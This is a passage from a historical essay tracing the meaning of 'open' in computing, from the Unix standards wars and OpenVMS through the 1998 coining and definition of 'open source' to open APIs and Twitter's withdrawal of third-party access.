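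Russell also argues that talk of openness hides how much the Internet and other "open" systems still depend on hierarchy. The title of his chapter on the Internet refers to "the advantages of autocratic design", and ARPA's ultimatum of 1983 is a good example. Another came in 1992, when the Internet was running short of addresses and several of its leaders favoured replacing IP with a protocol from Open Systems Interconnection. Hundreds of engineers protested, and the leaders lost their positions. Russell presents this as prejudice against a defeated rival. Dave Crocker, who had belonged to the engineers' steering group, called that a "gross mischaracterization" in *OSI* (Crocker, 2013), a message to the same mailing list as Chiappa's. He believed that the protocol had a reasonable chance until the Internet's governing board chose it before the community had finished comparing the candidates.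 If he is right, the revolt was about who had the authority to decide, which supports Russell's larger point about hierarchy better than Russell's own account does.

Some hierarchy is hard to avoid for technical reasons. Day and Zimmermann noted that certain names in a network must be unique, like telephone numbers, and that an administrator has to assign them. If two warehouses picked the same address, the network would have no way to route the sales department's question about lamps to the right one.

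## Open systems in the Unix market, 1984 to 1996

A network standard let a firm's computers exchange data, but the firm still could not move its programs from one make of computer to another. A stock-control program for an IBM machine used IBM's system calls, so someone had to rewrite it before it would run on a cheaper machine from another maker. In the 1980s "open systems" became the name for computers from competing makers that would all accept the same programs. Most makers proposed to build them on Unix, an operating system from AT&T's Bell Labs that already ran on many kinds of hardware.

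### Why buyers wanted to be able to leave

If a firm has trained its staff on one maker's machines and written software for them, changing makers may cost it far more than the hardware did. In *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*, Saloner (1988) worked out how this "lock-in" affects prices.

Suppose a computer costs its maker $100,000 to supply, and a disk drive that the customer will need later costs $20,000. Once the customer depends on the maker, she will pay up to $50,000 for the drive. Every maker expects this later profit of $30,000, so competition may push the price of the computer down to $70,000. In that case, the $30,000 the customer overpays for the drive equals the discount she received on the computer.

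Lock-in can still do harm. Suppose a second customer would pay only $30,000 for the drive, and the maker can't tell the two customers apart. Selling two drives at $30,000 brings a profit of $20,000, while selling one at $50,000 brings $30,000. The maker therefore charges $50,000, and the second customer goes without a drive that was worth $30,000 to him and would have cost $20,000 to make. Saloner also doubted that competition for new customers was so fierce, because there were few makers of complete systems. Those with many customers attracted more, since software firms preferred to write for the most common machines.

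This last effect hurt European makers badly. Siemens, the largest of them, had less than 10% of the European market, while IBM had roughly 35%. If the European makers made their machines compatible, software firms could treat all their customers as one market. In 1984 several of these makers formed X/Open. According to Kelty, its original members included Bull, Ericsson, ICL, Nixdorf, Olivetti, Philips and Siemens.

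### Definitions from X/Open and the POSIX work

X/Open published the first edition of its *Portability Guide* in July 1985. In it, X/Open promised a common environment for applications that would be "portable at the source code level to a wide range of machines". These "Open Systems" would let users "mix and match systems from different suppliers" instead of depending on one.

When someone asked on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, who had coined "open systems", Dave Decot of Hewlett-Packard (1991) quoted this passage as the earliest mention he had been able to find. But ISO had already used the phrase in naming its network committee in 1977, and Zimmermann had defined an open system by its ability to communicate with others. Intel had also used it as a sales term before the guide, in a May 1984 advertisement titled "The Difference Between an Open System and Everything Else".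 The guide helped change the purpose of openness from moving messages between machines, as ISO's committee had wanted, to moving the programs themselves, as X/Open wanted.

The standards bodies later combined the two aims. ISO/IEC's *Guide to the POSIX Open System Environment (OSE)* (1996), which came out of the same effort as the POSIX interface standard, divides the standards into two groups. Standards for application program interfaces govern how a program interacts with the computer it runs on, and so affect whether it can move to another. Standards for external interfaces govern how the computer interacts with users, stored data and other machines. The guide also says that people should be able to change systems without retraining, and that makers should have the "widest latitude" in how they build what lies behind the interfaces. It contains no mandatory requirements, and it warns that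 nobody can properly claim to conform to it.

NIST, the US standards agency, defined an open system environment for federal buyers as one that lets applications move between different makers' machines, work together across them, and run on larger or smaller ones. Its interfaces, protocols and data formats follow "nonproprietary specifications that evolve through open (public), consensus-based forums". A single firm's published interface does not meet this definition, because the firm can change it alone.

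### One program on two systems

A program that looks up lamps in a stock file might contain these two lines in C, the usual language for Unix programs:

```
fd = open("stock.txt", O_RDONLY);
n = read(fd, buffer, 512);
```

The first line is a call to the operating system that opens the file for reading only and returns a number identifying it. The second is a `read` call that copies up to 512 bytes into the memory named `buffer`. POSIX specifies both calls.

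Around 1990 a firm could have run this program on IBM's AIX or on Digital Equipment Corporation's Ultrix. Both companies had licensed Unix from AT&T and then changed it. AIX's file system kept a journal of changes to its structure so that it could be repaired quickly after a crash, while Ultrix used an older file system from the University of California, Berkeley. The companies' machines also had different processors, so a program compiled for one would not run on the other. But the firm had its own program's source code and each company supplied a compiler, so the firm could compile the same two lines on both machines and get the same lamps, without seeing the source code of either operating system. This is what X/Open meant by portability "at the source code level".

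Following a standard makes a program portable only to the extent that the standard covers the calls the program uses. Suppose a program has to lock a stock file because two clerks may try to update it at once. Berkeley's Unix had the call `flock`, which locked a whole file. AT&T's System V had `lockf`, which could lock part of one. A program that used `flock` would not compile on a system that offered only `lockf`. POSIX settled on a third call, `fcntl`, so programmers who wanted to be able to switch makers had to know which calls to avoid.

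### "Open" and "proprietary"

Computer buyers in the 1980s came to use "proprietary" as a criticism, although companies in most industries use the word to boast about exclusive technology. Kelty points out that the consistent opposite of "open" was "proprietary", not "closed".

There was little agreement on what "open" meant. Terry Critchley and K. C. Batty, who wrote *Open Systems: The Reality* (1993) for managers, claimed to have collected over a hundred definitions. According to Kelty, an open system might be one with readable source code or one with published interfaces, and access might extend to competitors or only to chosen partners. Bill Gates of Microsoft said that nothing was more open than the personal computer market, where users could choose the latest software. In *net.views*, a Usenet discussion, Bone (1992) agreed about the hardware but not about Microsoft's products. He wanted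 well-known interfaces implemented by "a variety of vendors", and DOS and Windows came from a single vendor. Bone worked for Dell, which made the hardware that met his definition. He conceded that people would use the term in the way that best suited their market position.

One of Critchley and Batty's anonymous speakers joked that to any supplier, "open" meant "our products" and "proprietary" meant "everyone else's products". Sun Microsystems' *System Interface Guide*, a technical manual, used a stricter definition, under which an interface was "open" if a group outside Sun controlled its specification. The manual's examples include POSIX, X/Open's guide and AT&T's System V Interface Definition, which belonged to a single company.

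For many buyers, "open" was code for "not-IBM", Sharpe (2022) writes in a retrospective on the British industry. He dates this usage to about 1991, when Unix International, a trade group, reported that 97% of workstations could run Unix but only 23% of large business systems, IBM's stronghold, could. The usage was already out of date, however, because in the same month IBM announced software that followed the Open Systems Interconnection standards for its proprietary AS/400 computers.

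By Kelty's account, only one of the hundred definitions came close to addressing the law. A speaker at a trade show in 1990 reportedly proposed that a technology is open if a request for access to it gets a price list in reply, and not open if the reply is a letter from a lawyer. Under this test, anyone must be able to buy the technology on published terms, without negotiation or a secrecy agreement, but the buyer need not be allowed to copy it, alter it or pass it on.

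### Four organisations and one operating system

While AT&T was a regulated telephone monopoly, it could not compete in the computer market, and Saloner says it "essentially gave" Unix away to several users. Companies and universities licensed the source code and adapted it. By the mid-1980s, more than 100 versions were in active use. Every maker had a commercial reason to add features that its rivals lacked, and programs that used those features were hard to move to another version of Unix.

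A Unix users' group called /usr/group published a standard list of system calls in 1984, but manufacturers ignored it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) used the list as the starting point for its POSIX standard, published in 1988. Meanwhile, AT&T had issued its own System V Interface Definition. Rivals distrusted the definition even though it was public, because AT&T also wrote the first product to follow it and could change both together, leaving everyone else to catch up.

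X/Open tried to cover both POSIX and AT&T's definition in a single guide. Choosing Unix was risky because the group existed to avoid domination by an outsider's proprietary standard, and AT&T owned Unix. Saloner quotes the business scholar Landis Gabel, who concluded in 1987 that X/Open would rather risk exploitation by AT&T than by IBM.

In October 1987, AT&T agreed to buy 20% of Sun Microsystems, and the two companies announced that they would merge their versions of Unix. Other computer makers feared that Sun would always get new releases first. *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars* (Salus, 2015) describes a meeting that followed on 7 January 1988 at Digital's offices in Palo Alto, with Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, NCR, Unisys and others. On 17 May, IBM, Digital, Hewlett-Packard, Apollo, Bull, Nixdorf and Siemens announced the Open Software Foundation. Sponsors each pledged $4.5 million a year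 for three years and together controlled 75% of the board seats. Ordinary members paid $25,000 a year and could contribute ideas.

The Open Software Foundation intended to supply working code as well as specifications. Its staff would invite submissions, choose the best and license the result to anyone. It planned to begin with IBM's AIX but later assembled a system called OSF/1 from several sources instead.

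AT&T's supporters organised in turn. In October 1988, 18 companies known as the Archer Group committed themselves to System V. They claimed to account for about 75% of Unix systems sold, according to Tech Monitor, a trade news service. AT&T offered to put Unix into a separate subsidiary, give all makers equal access and let the group advise on licensing. Tech Monitor judged that AT&T had conceded everything that originally drove the rebels out, but they stayed out. By the end of November, the Archer companies and others had founded Unix International, with AT&T and 28 other members. Its organising chairman, Donald Herman, said in the founding announcement that it would guide the development of System V so that it remained an industry standard. Large hardware makers paid $500,000 to join at the top level, and the cheapest membership cost $10,000, according to Tech Monitor.

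About ten companies belonged to both camps. Some joined a rival group to avoid appearing opposed to openness, and others joined to monitor it. Nearly all the main rivals also belonged to X/Open. X/Open's *X-Open To Help Unix International With CAE Conformance* (1989) lists AT&T and Sun as members alongside IBM, Digital and Hewlett-Packard. X/Open tested products rather than selling an operating system, and makers could put its logo on those that passed.

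| | Began | Who took part | What it produced | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSIX | 1984 | Members of a professional society, the IEEE | An interface standard | Joined with the Unix specification in 2001 |
| X/Open | 1984 | European makers, later firms from both camps | A guide, tests and a brand | Received the Unix trademark; merged in 1996 |
| Open Software Foundation | May 1988 | IBM, Digital, Hewlett-Packard and allies | Working code, including OSF/1 | Merged with X/Open in 1996 |
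| Unix International | Late 1988 | AT&T, Sun and allies | Plans for the development of System V | Closed at the end of 1993 |

By 1993 the two camps had more to fear from Microsoft than from each other, and they agreed to develop a common environment. AT&T sold its Unix business to Novell, a maker of network software, and Novell gave the Unix trademark to X/Open. According to The Open Group's history, this separated the Unix brand from any one company's code. From 1995 a system could be called UNIX if it passed X/Open's tests, regardless of whose code it was based on. Digital Equipment Corporation's version of OSF/1, the system that AT&T's opponents had created, then qualified. *Digital to Rename DEC OSF/1 Operating System "Digital Unix"* (1995) announced that it would take the name of AT&T's system. X/Open and the Open Software Foundation merged in 1996 to form The Open Group.

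Kelty regards the whole effort as a failure, since Microsoft's Windows and Windows NT took much of the market that open systems were supposed to win. The effort does seem to have failed to produce a single, dominant Unix, but his judgement is too harsh on the standards. Buyers had spent more than $23 billion on systems with X/Open's brand by the start of 1997, and the POSIX calls in the stock program still work.

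### VMS becomes OpenVMS

Other operating systems could also follow Unix standards, and Digital's VMS eventually did, though the company resisted at first. When the US Air Force specified a standard system for a $3.5 billion contract, Digital objected because it wanted to offer a proprietary one. The government rejected the objection in 1987, and Saloner cites the case as an example of how shunning open systems hurt a manufacturer.

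Three years later the company had changed its position. In *Open Systems Computing On All Digital Platforms* (1990), Digital Equipment Corporation promised to make VMS conform to POSIX and to the third edition of X/Open's guide, and its president, Kenneth Olsen, said, "We are an Open Systems company." HP's history of the system dates the name OpenVMS to this announcement, but the announcement itself still used "VMS". Digital officially changed the name on 15 July 1992, in *Digital Introduces First Generation of OpenVMS Alpha-Ready Systems* (1992).

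Digital's VMS had earned X/Open's basic brand. An officer of X/Open called it the first American system outside the Unix family to do so, and the second in the world. The brand was commercially valuable because European buyers often required it.

People who worked with VMS still disagree about the name OpenVMS. On a mailing list for collectors of old computers, Eric Smith accused Digital's marketers of "usurping" a word that customers had begun to like. Davies (2011) defended the name in reply, saying that it reflected the brand and the support for POSIX. Smith also passed on a joke that "Open" was a verb whose object was the customer's wallet. On the same list Allison, who remembered seeing the name internally in 1991, said that it helped salespeople counter the idea that VMS was sealed. In her account, VMS was as open as a system could be "without giving the code away". Winalski (2024),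 in *Other POSIX Candidates?*, traced the name to Digital's POSIX product and called the change "expensive and stupid".

Bone's more precise objection was that only one company made VMS. It failed his test in 1992 for that reason, and no set of standard calls could change that. X/Open instead based its brand on whether the system accepted programs that followed the guide.

Which test matters depends on the customer's programs. A firm that had kept to X/Open's calls could leave Digital for a Unix maker, as the 1985 guide had promised. But the new name changed nothing for firms whose programs relied on VMS's own calls, as many years' worth of existing programs did. In its announcement, Digital also promised these customers that typically more than 80% of their investment in OpenVMS would carry over to its next generation of machines at no extra cost. That was a good reason to stay with Digital,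 but the maker of a proprietary system could have promised the same.

### Kelty's blind spot

Kelty argues that advocates of open systems overlooked intellectual property, and that the Unix contest went wrong for this reason. His argument runs as follows:

1. Buyers wanted a market in which many makers sold interchangeable products.
2. Such a market needs applications that run on every maker's system, so the operating systems have to behave alike.
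3. Operating systems cannot behave alike unless their makers share source code.
4. Copyright, patents and trade secrets gave each maker exclusive control over its own code, and competition gave it a reason to make that code different.
5. Nobody in the industry proposed to give up this control. Makers therefore had to cooperate and compete over the same thing, and no consortium could reconcile the two.

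As evidence for the fourth step, Kelty quotes the marketing consultant Regis McKenna, who advised companies in 1989 to support new standards early so that they could help control them. McKenna warned that a company that only followed standards would be selling a commodity, so it "must keep something proprietary". For the fifth step, Kelty relies on the hundred definitions, of which only the story about the price list touched on legal rights. He believes free software later corrected this oversight, and he cites the programmer Richard Stallman, who objected that open systems merely gave users a choice of masters.

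The third step is the weakest. The stock program ran on AIX and Ultrix although IBM and Digital did not share their changes. Saloner had explained why such compatibility need not ruin the makers. He compared computers to cars, which take the same petrol but have very different engines, and to stereo components, which share plugs without being identical. He distinguished open systems, which have standard interfaces, from open architectures, which have standard internal designs. Makers of open systems could still compete on speed, reliability and special features, and could use patents or secrecy to protect what they invented behind the interface. Open systems therefore did not inevitably lead to McKenna's commodity.

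Kelty could reply that interfaces never cover everything, as the two ways of locking a file show. Saloner himself called written specifications "necessarily incomplete" and thought the Open Software Foundation had an advantage because its code would remove any doubt about what the standard was. Shared code makes systems behave alike more reliably than a document can. But the foundation planned to share code among competitors by licensing it under ordinary copyright law. Intellectual property meant that companies had to negotiate to share code, but it did not make sharing impossible.

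People saw more of the problem than "blind spot" suggests. In 1988 AT&T's rivals complained that its licences had begun to restrict how they could modify the code and to require that they follow its interface definition. Saloner warned that a firm with even a little proprietary control over an "open" system could later hold its licensees hostage. He urged large buyers to refuse any common system unless a non-profit body licensed it. The Open Software Foundation was such a body and had helped to pay for his research, so his advice suited the foundation. Still, it shows that people were arguing about who should own the standard system, though hardly anyone questioned whether it needed an owner. In its guide to the POSIX environment, the IEEE also warned that following a standard may require the use of patents, and disclaimed any duty to find out whose.

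Saloner explains the split by the parties' incentives. IBM and Digital earned large profits from customers who could not easily leave, and would probably have preferred that nobody start the open systems movement. Once it was under way, they were better off inside it, but they still gained from every year of confusion. AT&T hoped to own the winning standard. Users stood to gain most from a single Unix, but they were not represented in the negotiations. This account fits the events of October 1988 better than Kelty's does, because the split continued even after AT&T gave way on access and licensing, the grievances that came from its ownership of the code. Nokia's *The UNIX wars*, a short history from Bell Labs, likewise stresses that several of the foundation's backers were selling proprietary rivals to Unix, though Bell Labs was AT&T's laboratory and hardly neutral.

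Saloner did less well as a forecaster. He correctly expected the split to hurt users, but he thought that one camp would win or that both would survive, and he did not foresee that they would merge under pressure from Microsoft. One reason is that he counted Microsoft's DOS as an open system. Unix made up 10% of the American computer market by value in 1987, and forecasters expected 20% by 1991. Saloner added DOS, at 24% and an expected 28%, and concluded that open systems might soon have half the market. He could count DOS as open because dozens of companies made computers that ran it. Kelty instead treats Microsoft's success as the return of proprietary computing, since one company owned the systems. A firm that bought personal computers in 1993 could switch hardware makers freely, but it could get Windows only from Microsoft.

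## Open source software and its 1998 definition

A firm whose stock program used only POSIX calls could move from IBM's AIX to Digital's Ultrix, but it could not correct a fault in either operating system and give the repaired version to its suppliers. Richard Stallman objected to such restrictions, arguing that open systems gave users only a choice of masters.

Stallman had been campaigning since 1983 for what he called free software. Stallman, in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, calls a program free if its users have certain freedoms, usually counted as four:

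- to run the program;
- to study and change it;
- to redistribute exact copies;
- to redistribute changed versions.

A free program therefore has to come with its source code, but a seller may charge for a copy. Stallman explains that "free" is meant as in "free speech", not "free beer".

His movement began work on a free operating system, GNU, in 1984 and wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL) for it. The GPL lets anyone change a program, but it uses copyright to require that whoever distributes the changed version offer its source code and pass on the same freedoms. This condition is known as copyleft. It would have prevented AT&T's Unix licensees from keeping their improvements to themselves, as they did. Copyleft dealt directly with ownership of code, which Kelty calls the blind spot of open systems.

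### How the term was proposed

The name "free software" confused newcomers from the start. Peterson (2018), in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, recalls that they took "free" to refer to the price. Experienced programmers then had to explain that it meant free as in speech, not free as in beer, which drew the conversation away from the software itself. Christine Peterson was executive director of the Foresight Institute, a Californian think tank concerned with nanotechnology and AI. In late 1997 the institute held weekly meetings on computer security. The participants saw free software as a promising way to make programs safer, but agreed that it needed a clearer name.

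The matter became urgent when Netscape decided to release the source code of its web browser. Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of free software, arrived on 2 February 1998 to help the company plan the release. Peterson thought of "open source software" that week and tried it on at least four people. Three liked it, but the fourth, a friend in marketing, felt that people had already overused and abused the word "open". He had good grounds, because Unix advertising had used the word for ten years. Lycklama, a veteran of the Unix standards work, writes in *history of community help for unix users everywhere* (2023) that he named his consultancy Open Systems Technology Associates in 1992. Peterson thought her friend was right in theory, but she had no better term.

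On 5 February a small group met at VA Research, which sold computers running the free operating system Linux, to discuss how to promote free software to companies. Peterson was not a programmer and doubted that the others would accept a new term, "open source", from her. Her ally Todd Anderson, a programmer, simply used it in a sentence about something else. A few minutes later another participant used it too, apparently without noticing. Towards the end the group compared it with "free software" and "sourceware", and chose "open source" by loose consensus. The choice of name takes up about a tenth of Peterson's notes.

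Netscape and the publisher O'Reilly & Associates were using the term "open source" by the end of the month. In April Tim O'Reilly, the publisher's founder, gathered leading developers for a meeting he had announced as a "Freeware Summit". They preferred the new term, and according to Foresight Institute's *1998*, his vice president Sara Winge asked the hotel staff to change the sign.

Accounts differ on why the new term was adopted. Peterson writes that nobody raised political objections to "free software" and that the only problem was clarity. The Open Source Initiative, which Raymond and the programmer Bruce Perens founded that February, writes in its history that the group also wanted a label distinct from the "philosophically- and politically-focused" one. Raymond, in a comment under Peterson's article, endorsed her account but added that he had seen the meeting as a way to plan a marketing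 campaign and had liked the term partly because it was "ideologically neutral". These accounts are compatible if Peterson is describing the security meetings of 1997 and the others are describing the meeting at VA Research. Stallman accepts that the term was first meant to prevent a misunderstanding, but believes that the people who broke away were mainly uneasy about his movement's ethical demands.

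### From Debian's guidelines to ten rules

The new term needed a definition, and Perens had already written most of one. He had led Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a complete operating system from Linux and thousands of other programs. Debian had to decide which programs were free enough to include, so Perens drafted a set of guidelines, and Debian's developers revised them by email in June 1997.

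Perens turned the guidelines into the Open Source Definition mostly by removing references to Debian. Debian's eighth guideline, for example, ruled out licences specific to Debian, while the definition rules out licences specific to any product. In the fourth guideline, "the Debian group" encouraged authors not to restrict changes to their files. An early text in the magazine Linux Gazette, *The Open Source Definition*, attributes the same advice to "The Open Source Trust".

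As Perens explains in *Analysis of the Open Source Definition*, the definition specifies what a licence may contain and is not itself a licence, so programmers can choose among many licences that meet it, including the GPL. The current text has ten rules, and the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives the reason for each.

Rules 1 to 4 deal with the code. Anyone may sell the program or give it away as part of a larger collection without paying a royalty (rule 1). The program must come with its source code, or users must have an easy way to get it for no more than the cost of copying (rule 2). The source must also be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". A company could otherwise publish the line `total = price * quantity` as `a = b * c`, strip out every comment, and claim to have released its source. (The same phrase caused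 difficulty in 2024, when the Initiative had to define open source for AI.)

Under rule 3, the licence must let people change the program and distribute the result on the original terms. It need not require those terms, so licences with and without copyleft both qualify. Rule 4 protects the author's reputation. An author may require changed versions to carry a different name, or require people to distribute their changes as separate "patch" files, which users combine with the original when they compile it.

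Under rule 5, a licence must not discriminate against any person or group. The Initiative argues that a project gains most when the widest variety of people can contribute. Under rule 6, a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", and the Initiative gives business and genetic research as examples. Its main aim in rule 6 was to exclude licences that bar commercial use, because it wanted companies to join in.

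The two rules are strict. A licence may warn users that American law restricts the export of some software, but it may not include that restriction among its own terms. A programmer who forbids weapons makers or torturers to use her program cannot call it open source.

One argument for this strictness is practical. Debian combines thousands of programs by different authors. If one author excluded arms makers, another abortion clinics and a third oil companies, a hospital or a power station would have to read every licence before using the software, and could use the whole collection only for purposes to which no author objected. However, the rules also prevent authors from using their licences, the one legal tool they control, to stop harmful uses, and leave that task to governments, which may not act.

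Rules 7 to 10 stop a licensor from taking back indirectly what the other rules grant. The rights pass to everyone who receives a copy, with no further agreement to sign (rule 7), and they still apply if someone takes the program out of the product it came in (rule 8). A licence cannot require every other program on the same disc to be open source (rule 9). The GPL complies because it extends only to code that forms a single work with the GPL program. Rule 10, a later addition, bars terms that depend on a particular technology, such as a button that users must click to accept the licence, because someone who copies the program from a CD-ROM may never see the button.

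Nearly all programs that meet these rules are also free software, so for most purposes the 1998 group had given an existing category of software a new name. The exceptions Stallman lists include Open Watcom, a set of compilers whose licence does not let users keep changed versions private.

### Caldera, intelligence work and the claim to the term

Peterson wrote in her account that, to her knowledge, nobody had confirmed any use of "open source" for software before 1998. Readers soon pointed out an earlier use in a press release that Caldera (1996), a software company in Utah, issued on 10 September 1996 under the heading "Caldera Announces Open-Source Code Model for DOS". Caldera had bought DR DOS, a rival to Microsoft's MS-DOS, from Novell that July and planned to publish the source code on the Internet early in 1997.

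Caldera was publicly using "open source" as a term for software seventeen months before the meeting at VA Research. The heading alone could be read as referring to a model with open "source code", with the two words adjacent only by chance. But the release also mentions Caldera's "open-source technology direction" and an "open-source development environment", neither of which includes the word "code". Tech Monitor used the term too, describing the planned product, OpenDOS, as "commercial-grade open-source".

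Caldera, however, was using the term for something else. Individuals could get the OpenDOS source free for personal use, but anyone redistributing the system commercially had to buy a licence. That breaks rule 1, which forbids a fee for such sales, and rule 7, which forbids requiring a further licence. Few people may have noticed the difference in 1996. *News And Views* (1996), in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, reported the DR DOS release and a new component of GNU together under the heading "Out in the Open", although Stallman's movement would have rejected Caldera's terms.

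Intelligence agencies had used the phrase "open source" for much longer. They meant a source of information that anyone can consult, such as a newspaper or a radio broadcast, rather than an informer or a tapped telephone. Peterson knew of this use, and Raymond wrote that he had seen the connection at once and welcomed the link to a respectable term. In the software phrase, however, "source" refers to source code. The intelligence term also implies less than the 1998 group intended, because it means only that people may read the material. An analyst who quotes a newspaper has no right to reprint it.

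Peterson can no longer claim to have been the first to use the words for software. One reader suggested that she had seen Caldera's press release and forgotten it, but offered no evidence. She can still claim to have proposed the term in the sense that spread, meaning software that anyone may use, change and share. Perens can take credit for the definition, and Raymond and O'Reilly for most of the persuasion. None of them invented the practice, since university programmers were already exchanging fixes to Unix on magnetic tape in the 1970s.

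### A term without an owner

The founders of the Open Source Initiative wanted the same control over "open source" that The Open Group has over the name UNIX. They hoped to register the term as a certification mark, a trademark that shows a product meets the standard set by the mark's owner. In June 1999 the Initiative announced that the application had lapsed and that the US trademark office was very unlikely to register the term because it was too descriptive. Trademark law generally leaves descriptive words free for everyone to use.

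The Initiative's authority has since rested on persuasion and habit. It reviews licences against the definition and publishes a list of those it has approved. Companies, public bodies and projects consult the list so that they don't have to judge each licence themselves. The Initiative can object publicly if a company misuses the term, but it has no trademark in "open source" to enforce.

The 1998 definition has had less influence outside the software industry. Stallman quotes the state of Kansas, which defined open source software as software whose source code is "freely and publicly available", whatever the licence lets people do with it. He also quotes the novelist Neal Stephenson, who wrote that Linux was open source "meaning, simply, that anyone can get copies of its source code files". Stallman attributes both definitions to the ordinary English meaning of the words, not to carelessness.

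### Hard cases

Software that fits the Kansas definition but fails the Initiative's is called "source available". The idea that people may see code without being free to reuse it is much older than the name. In *Two Bits*, Kelty (2008) describes the licence under which AT&T supplied Unix to universities until about 1982, usually for a service charge of $150 to $800. Researchers received the source code and could change it as they liked, but they could not publish any part of it, distribute it or use it outside their laboratories. A generation of students learned how an operating system works from Unix, but its licence would have failed rules 1, 3 and 6.

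Other licences allow nearly everything but exclude certain businesses. HashiCorp released Terraform, a program for setting up servers, under an open source licence in 2014. In August 2023 it moved new versions to the Business Source License, which lets anyone read, change and use the code, except to offer a product that competes with HashiCorp's own. Each version becomes open source after four years. Companies that adopt such terms usually argue that large cloud providers sell the software as a service and contribute little in return. That may well be true, but running a competing service is a field of endeavour, so the licence fails rule 6 until the four years are up. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 has special terms for large hosting companies, and it would fail in the same way if it covered an ordinary program.

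Software can also meet the definition while its users gain little. Stallman's example is TiVo, a maker of television recorders that ran on Linux. The source code was available under the GPL, and owners could change and compile it. But the recorder only ran programs with the company's digital signature, so it would not run the owners' versions. All ten rules in the definition concern the licence for the source code, not the machine that runs it. Stallman's movement wrote the third version of the GPL partly to prohibit TiVo's practice, but Linux stayed with the second.

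A program can meet every rule in the definition and still be a poor open system. Suppose a stock program under an open source licence saves its records in a format that its developers have never documented. A record might consist of a product number, a quantity and a byte whose bits mark the product as reserved or overdue. A programmer at another company who wants to read these files has to work out the format from the code. Subject to the licence, she may copy the file-reading code into her own program, which the maker of a proprietary program would be unlikely to allow. But the code shows only what the current version does. She cannot tell which details the developers mean to keep, and the next version may swap two of the fields.

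NIST's definition of an open system required publicly agreed specifications. This program has none, so it is the reverse of OpenVMS. Well-known programs have this problem too. A standards report from USENIX, an association of Unix users and developers, noted recurrent trouble with where open source applications such as the Apache web server keep certain files and how they handle their options.

### The "true delivery" of open systems

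X/Open's successor nevertheless came to present open source as the fulfilment of its own work. The Open Group's *History and Timeline* suggests that open source "can be seen as the true delivery of Open Systems". (Kelty's book attributes the sentence to Raymond.)

The claim has some merit. Open systems were supposed to free customers from dependence on one maker, and a firm that runs Linux can buy it from several companies, switch between them, or hire a programmer and maintain it independently. Shared code also fills the gaps that Saloner saw in written specifications. The two kinds of openness can also reinforce each other. In June 1996, Caldera announced Caldera Open Linux, a version of Linux that was to be POSIX-certified and available on the Internet with its full source code (Caldera 1996). A customer could have switched from such a system to any other POSIX system, or kept it and modified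 the code.

X/Open wanted a market of competing systems with a common interface, and the makers of those systems expected to keep their code to themselves. Open source, by contrast, usually gives many suppliers the same code, so they also share its faults. A customer who wants to replace that code still needs the documented interfaces and formats that the ten rules leave out. Kelty objects that treating open source as a continuation of open systems disavows the central role of the law, since the change came from licences that made sharing possible among rivals. The Open Group's planning also fits badly with the idea that open source fulfilled the promise of open systems. Its strategy text *open source strategy open group* admits that the organisation had not foreseen the success of open source and had to "catch up". It adds that if the organisation could not make open source part of its work,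 "it's time to change the name of our organization".

Stallman objects that open source advocates recommend sharing code because it produces powerful and reliable programs, which leaves them with no argument against a proprietary program that works better. He expects an open source enthusiast to admire such a program and ask for a copy, while a free software supporter would refuse it and help write a free replacement. He also points to proposals for open source software that restricts what people can do with films and music they have bought. If many volunteers improved such software, he argues, it would become better at restricting its users.

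Stallman argues that the terms themselves cause some of the confusion. "Free software" has two natural meanings, one of them correct, and a newcomer who has learned the slogan "free speech, not free beer" will not mix them up again. The only natural meaning of "open source" is that people can look at the code, which is not the official definition. The examples from Kansas and Stephenson support his argument, and Caldera's use of the phrase in 1996 was closer to the natural meaning than to the one Perens later defined.

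Stallman's prediction is harder to assess. He expects people who chose open source software for its practical benefits to return to proprietary software as soon as it offers them more, because nobody has taught them to value freedom. Among developers, HashiCorp's change of licence fits this prediction. But within weeks a group of companies and users, including some of HashiCorp's competitors, had begun developing a separate version of Terraform, called OpenTofu, from the last open source release. The old licence still gave them the right to do this, although many of them had commercial reasons.

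## Open APIs: using a service that someone else runs

An open API is a published interface through which outside programs can use a service's data and functions. The owner still runs and controls the service. Websites began to publish such interfaces in the 2000s, and dependence on other companies' services became common. A firm that builds on such a service has no copy of the code to fall back on, unlike the developers of OpenTofu, who could carry on without HashiCorp because they already had the code.

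Suppose the lamp warehouse puts its stock records online. A shop's program sends the request `GET /stock?product=lamp` and gets back `{"product": "lamp", "quantity": 430}`. The shop's programmer needs to know only the form of the request and the reply. She usually also needs a key, a secret string that her program sends with each request so that the warehouse can tell who sent it. The warehouse is still a closed system by Chuang and colleagues' definition, because outsiders can work with it but cannot see how it operates.

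### Shared interfaces, single services and OpenAPI

The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) describes an API as a set of commands for interacting with "a programming language, application, library, or service". That covers both POSIX's `read` call and the interface of a social network such as Twitter. Many makers implemented `read`, so a firm that disliked one maker's system could move its program to another. Programs that used Twitter's interface, however, depended on Twitter's machines, and a rival that copied every call would still not have had Twitter's posts.

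The OpenAPI Specification is a common format for describing web interfaces in a file that both people and programs can read. The warehouse's file would list the address `/stock`, the product name that each request must include, and the whole number called `quantity` that the reply contains. A tool can use this file to produce a manual or much of the code that the shop needs to make requests. The format is an open standard, but it can describe a private interface, such as a bank's service that only its own staff may use.

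### How Twitter withdrew access

Twitter launched its API in September 2006, when the site was six months old, and for most purposes it was free. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) describes the "ecosystem" of apps, tools and experiments that grew up around it. One of the apps, Twitterrific, existed before Twitter's own iPhone app. Engadget's *Twitter’s new developer terms ban third-party clients* credits Twitterrific with coining the word "tweet". Twitter began tightening access long before Elon Musk bought it in 2022. According to heise online's *Usage-based instead of flat rate*, the API was wide open only until about 2010, and Twitter then capped usage.

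In January 2023 Twitter cut off Twitterrific and several other apps that people used in place of its own. It said it was enforcing "long-standing" rules but did not say which. About a week later it added a rule against using the API to create "a substitute or similar service or product". Twitter's claim to be enforcing long-standing rules fits poorly with its record, since Engadget notes that in 2021 it had removed a passage that discouraged such apps without forbidding them.

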